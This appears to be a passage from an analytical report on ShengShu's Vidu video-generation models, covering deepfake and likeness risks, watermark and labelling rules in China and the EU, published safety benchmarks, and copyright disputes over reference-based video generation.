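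Motus builds on UniDiffuser, a 2023 method by Bao, Zhu and others that gives each type of data its own noise level. With this method, a single network that handles both video and robot movements can serve as a simulator and a controller. If the movements are clean and the future video is noise, the network predicts what the movements will cause. If the video is clean and the movements are noise, it infers which movements would produce that video. When both start as noise, it generates a plan of movements and a video of the result together.

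The case for starting with video is that robot data is scarce. Recording a robot arm takes a machine, an operator and a lot of time, while vast numbers of videos of people lifting, pouring and opening things already exist. Zhu argues that varied data centred on video is the most practical route to a general world model. A network trained on thousands of videos of people carrying trays might need only a few robot recordings to learn to carry one.

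Vidu's popularity with video users is only weak evidence that Motubrain will work, because a robot has to get the physics right and video doesn't record weight, grip or force. Viewers may accept movement that merely looks right, but a robot that misjudges the weight of a tray will drop it. ShengShu says Motus can handle unfamiliar situations without extra training and adapt to different robots, but 刘 gives no test results for either claim.

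## Likeness, copyright and labelling of generated video

To fake a video of a real person talking, a forger needs the person's face, a voice and lips that match the words. In August 2025, Vidu's developer documentation still listed video generation, sound generation and lip-syncing as separate functions, so a customer had to combine them. Vidu Q3 can generate video, speech and matching lip movements in one clip. Skilled people could already make such fakes, but making them now takes much less work.

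### Faces and voices of real people

Suppose the portrait of the baker shows a real woman who owns a shop nearby, and a competitor uses it to make a video in which she tells a customer that her bread is three days old. Q3 can take her face from the portrait, but not her voice. In April 2026, Tencent Cloud's *SubmitImageToVideoViduJob*, a page for developers who use Vidu through Tencent, listed ready-made voices and ruled out voice cloning. The woman's regular customers would probably notice the wrong voice, but strangers who saw the clip online would not.

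Vidu Q4 Preview may remove this obstacle because it accepts audio references. A user could try uploading a recording of the baker's voice, though it is unclear how closely the model would copy it.

Vidu also advertises that its S2 model can use a reference picture to replace the subject of a live video stream. In principle, a caller could use this to appear as someone else during a conversation, when the other person has little time to check.

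The known examples are milder. In the headline of its October test of Q4 Preview, 爱范儿 said it had turned Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic into a boy band dancing to the pop song "APT." The article doesn't describe the clip or mention whether either man agreed to it. Few viewers would think the dance was real, but the same pictures with a different prompt could produce a believable video of a resignation speech.

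Users of Vidu S1, the live-video model, have reportedly animated dead relatives, who can't consent. China's Civil Code forbids people to make or publish somebody's likeness without permission, with some exceptions, and gives voices similar protection. After a death, the spouse, children and parents can take action against someone who harms the dead person's likeness or reputation. *The law of digital afterlife* (Cheng, 2025) examines how these provisions apply to AI "resurrection". The relatives who could object are often the ones who want the video, so the law is most useful when an outsider makes it, and much less useful when a relative wants a video that the dead person would have hated.

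On 3 April 2026, China's internet regulator published draft rules on "digital virtual humans", covering personal rights, labelling, registration and security assessments, according to *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* (黄, 2026). The draft defines digital virtual humans as virtual figures that imitate human appearance and have features such as a voice or the ability to interact. Characters in Vidu S1 seem to fit this definition.

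### ShengShu's rules for customers

Vidu's *Terms of Use* (2025), ShengShu's terms for developers, took effect a year before Q3 came out. They prohibit customers from violating other people's likeness, privacy or intellectual property rights, and from passing off generated video as human work. Customers must also have all the permissions ShengShu needs to process the material they upload. The terms mention political figures only in a rule about usernames.

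The baker's competitor would clearly be breaking these terms, but customers only have to promise that they have permission, not prove it. ShengShu reserves the right to monitor and block content but accepts no duty to do so. If someone sues ShengShu over a customer's video, the customer has to cover ShengShu's losses.

ShengShu has some content moderation. Vidu's *Privacy Policy* (2025) for consumers lists two outside companies that review content, NetEase and Shumei, but not what they look for. The policy also allows Vidu to collect facial data from uploaded photos and videos to provide and improve its services, so the baker's face could end up in Vidu's records even though she never used the service. In Vidu's *Privacy Policy* (2025) for developers, ShengShu reserves the right to give illegal content and the user's account information to the authorities.

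ByteDance's editing app CapCut has a stricter rule and blocks uploaded pictures that contain real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. This would stop the competitor, but it would also stop the baker from using her own picture in her advertisement. Developers who use Seedance 2.0 through Cloudflare can instead send reference pictures through ByteDance's library of trusted virtual avatars. Cloudflare's settings for Q3 Pro include nothing comparable, though ShengShu may run checks that don't appear there.

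### Whether customers can switch the labels off

A generated video can carry a visible label in the picture and an embedded one in the file's metadata, where software can read it.

With Q3, the visible label is often optional. Alibaba Cloud's *Vidu-文生视频API参考*, a reference page for customers in mainland China, describes a setting that adds the words "内容由AI生成" ("content generated by AI") in the bottom right corner and is off by default. The Chinese reseller PPIO also lets customers turn the watermark on or off, supply their own image for it and choose the corner. A company could presumably use its logo, in which case viewers couldn't tell from the watermark that the video was made with AI.

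The embedded label is harder to avoid. Tencent Cloud's customers can write their own metadata, with fields for the producer, the distributor and an identification number for each. If they leave it empty, the file gets Vidu's default metadata. The page describes no way to omit the metadata, but customers can fill the fields with useless information. Screen recordings also don't preserve metadata, and many websites strip it when they convert uploaded videos.

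ShengShu's terms forbid customers and their users from removing, falsifying or covering the mark that identifies generated content. This leaves some doubt about whether a customer may omit the visible label from the start, since nothing would have been removed.

### Labelling duties in China

China's labelling rules have been in force since 1 September 2025 and require both kinds of label. They divide the work among three parties:

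- **The service that generates the video** must put a visible label on the opening frame and in a suitable place around the player. It must also embed metadata that marks the file as generated and gives the provider's name or code and a number for the content.
- **The platform that distributes the video** must check the metadata and tell viewers if the content is generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the video as generated, or the platform finds traces of generation, it must add a more cautious notice.
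- **The user who publishes the video** must declare that it is generated.

Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels.

A watermark that is off by default could be legal under an exception to the labelling rules. A provider may supply a video without the visible label if the user asks, as long as the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. The exception doesn't cover the embedded label. It is also unclear whether a customer who never changes the setting has "asked" for an unlabelled video.

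ShengShu could also argue that the duty to label falls on the app that offers Vidu's videos to the public. ShengShu's terms make developers responsible for the obligations that come with providing Vidu-related services to others. Developers can add the labels in a separate step. For example, Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos* describes a tool that adds a visible watermark and metadata to a finished file, with several of the same metadata field names as Tencent's page. The tool adds the visible watermark by default.

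### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Vidu's privacy policies include provisions for European users, so ShengShu evidently expects people in Europe to use Vidu. The AI Act applies to companies outside the European Union if they offer their systems there.

Article 50 gives different duties to the company that provides a video generator and the people who use it. The provider must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as generated. The marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. Vidu's metadata is machine-readable, but it isn't very robust because it disappears in a screen recording. ByteDance puts an invisible watermark in the picture itself for Seedance 2.0, which can survive more kinds of copying.

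People who use a generator professionally must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The fake confession about stale bread fits this definition, but the dancing executives may not, because the scene is so unlikely. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Someone who makes a clip purely for private, non-professional reasons has no duty under this article.

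Article 50 was scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market by that date until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty, so Q3's deadline depends on the final form of that extension. The proposal wouldn't cover Q4 Preview, which came out in October 2026.

### Safety tests

There seems to be no public safety test of Vidu Q3, but *T2VSafetyBench* (2024) tested an early version of Vidu with text prompts meant to elicit harmful videos. Vidu did well at avoiding pornography, illegal activities and copyright or trademark problems. It was weaker on disturbing content, where human assessors judged 53 percent of its results unsafe, compared with 22 percent for Runway's Gen-3 and 82 percent for Kling.

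These results are weak evidence about Q3. The early Vidu was silent, and a model can score well because it can't produce what the prompt describes, as the researchers found with one open model. Zhu Jun, ShengShu's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, so the test wasn't fully independent.

Testing with text prompts alone also misses the main risk of a service that accepts pictures. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who uploads pictures of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of them hugging. The pictures and the request are harmless, but the video shows an event that never happened. The researchers collected 392 such combinations of an opening picture and a prompt, in ten categories of harm, and had GPT-4o grade the videos from five models, which didn't include Vidu.

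Average harm scores, where lower is safer, ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for the open model CogVideoX. Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest average quality score, it seems partly because its filters rejected some requests. Filters that checked only the text or only the picture failed about 80 percent of the time in seven of the ten categories. A filter for Q3 would have to check the pictures, the prompt and the spoken lines together, and it still couldn't determine whether the baker had given permission.

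*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that generate sound. It covers 11 combinations of inputs, including audio and video references, and tests LTX-2 and Seedance 2.0 on all of them. The test would also suit Q4 Preview.

### The dispute over Seedance 2.0

Soon after ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026, a generated clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt drew Hollywood's attention. Six top studios demanded that ByteDance stop training its models on copyrighted material and prevent users from generating clips based on it. ByteDance then added safeguards to CapCut that block pictures of real faces and copyrighted characters. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* described the dispute as unresolved that spring, and it was unclear whether the safeguards also covered clips that customers generated through other companies' services.

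The clip also raised the issue of Cruise's likeness, which a studio's copyright in a film and its characters doesn't cover. An actor who objects to a fake performance would normally rely on likeness or publicity rights, even if the clip copies no film.

The studios addressed ByteDance, not ShengShu, but being based in China would not necessarily protect ShengShu from a lawsuit. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued MiniMax, another Chinese developer of video models, in California in September 2025.

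#### Training

Studios generally argue that a developer needs a licence to copy films for training, especially when the resulting model competes with them. Developers often reply that a model learns general patterns from the films, and that this is fair use under US law.

Both arguments would apply to Vidu as they do to Seedance, but ShengShu hasn't disclosed its training data, so a studio would need other evidence. If Q3 drew a recognizable film character from a vague text prompt, that would suggest the character was in the training data. A clip made from an uploaded reference picture is much weaker evidence, because the model could have copied the character from the picture.

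#### Generated clips

References make the second demand, to stop users from generating clips based on protected works, more relevant to Vidu because they work equally well for a customer's own mascot and for a superhero someone else owns.

爱范儿's testers recreated scenes from *Dune* and staged a fight between the heroes of two video games, *Black Myth: Wukong* and *Phantom Blade Zero*. They used reference images and mentioned no refusals. Q4 Preview evidently didn't block these well-known works, at least in the version they used.

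ShengShu's best defence would be that the user chose the picture and promised that they had the rights to it. It takes the same approach in its contests, where Vidu's *General Terms & Conditions* make entrants fully responsible for any infringement. It also accepts complaints from copyright owners and may then remove the material.

I find this defence only partly convincing. A promise between ShengShu and its customer doesn't bind a studio, which can still argue that ShengShu's computers made the copy and that the company charged for it. Removing a clip after a complaint also does little once people have downloaded it. The defence is weakest for Reference Hub, where ShengShu supplies the references itself. If any of those references copied a protected work, the company couldn't blame the user for uploading it.

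A reference-based service is also easier to filter in one respect, because the developer can compare the uploaded picture with a list of protected characters before generation starts. With only a text prompt, the developer has to guess whether "a boy wizard with round glasses" means a particular character. CapCut's block shows that such a check is practical, although it will miss altered pictures and may reject a parody or a licensed use. Imitations of a film's style or camera movement are harder to assess, partly because copyright generally doesn't protect a style as such.
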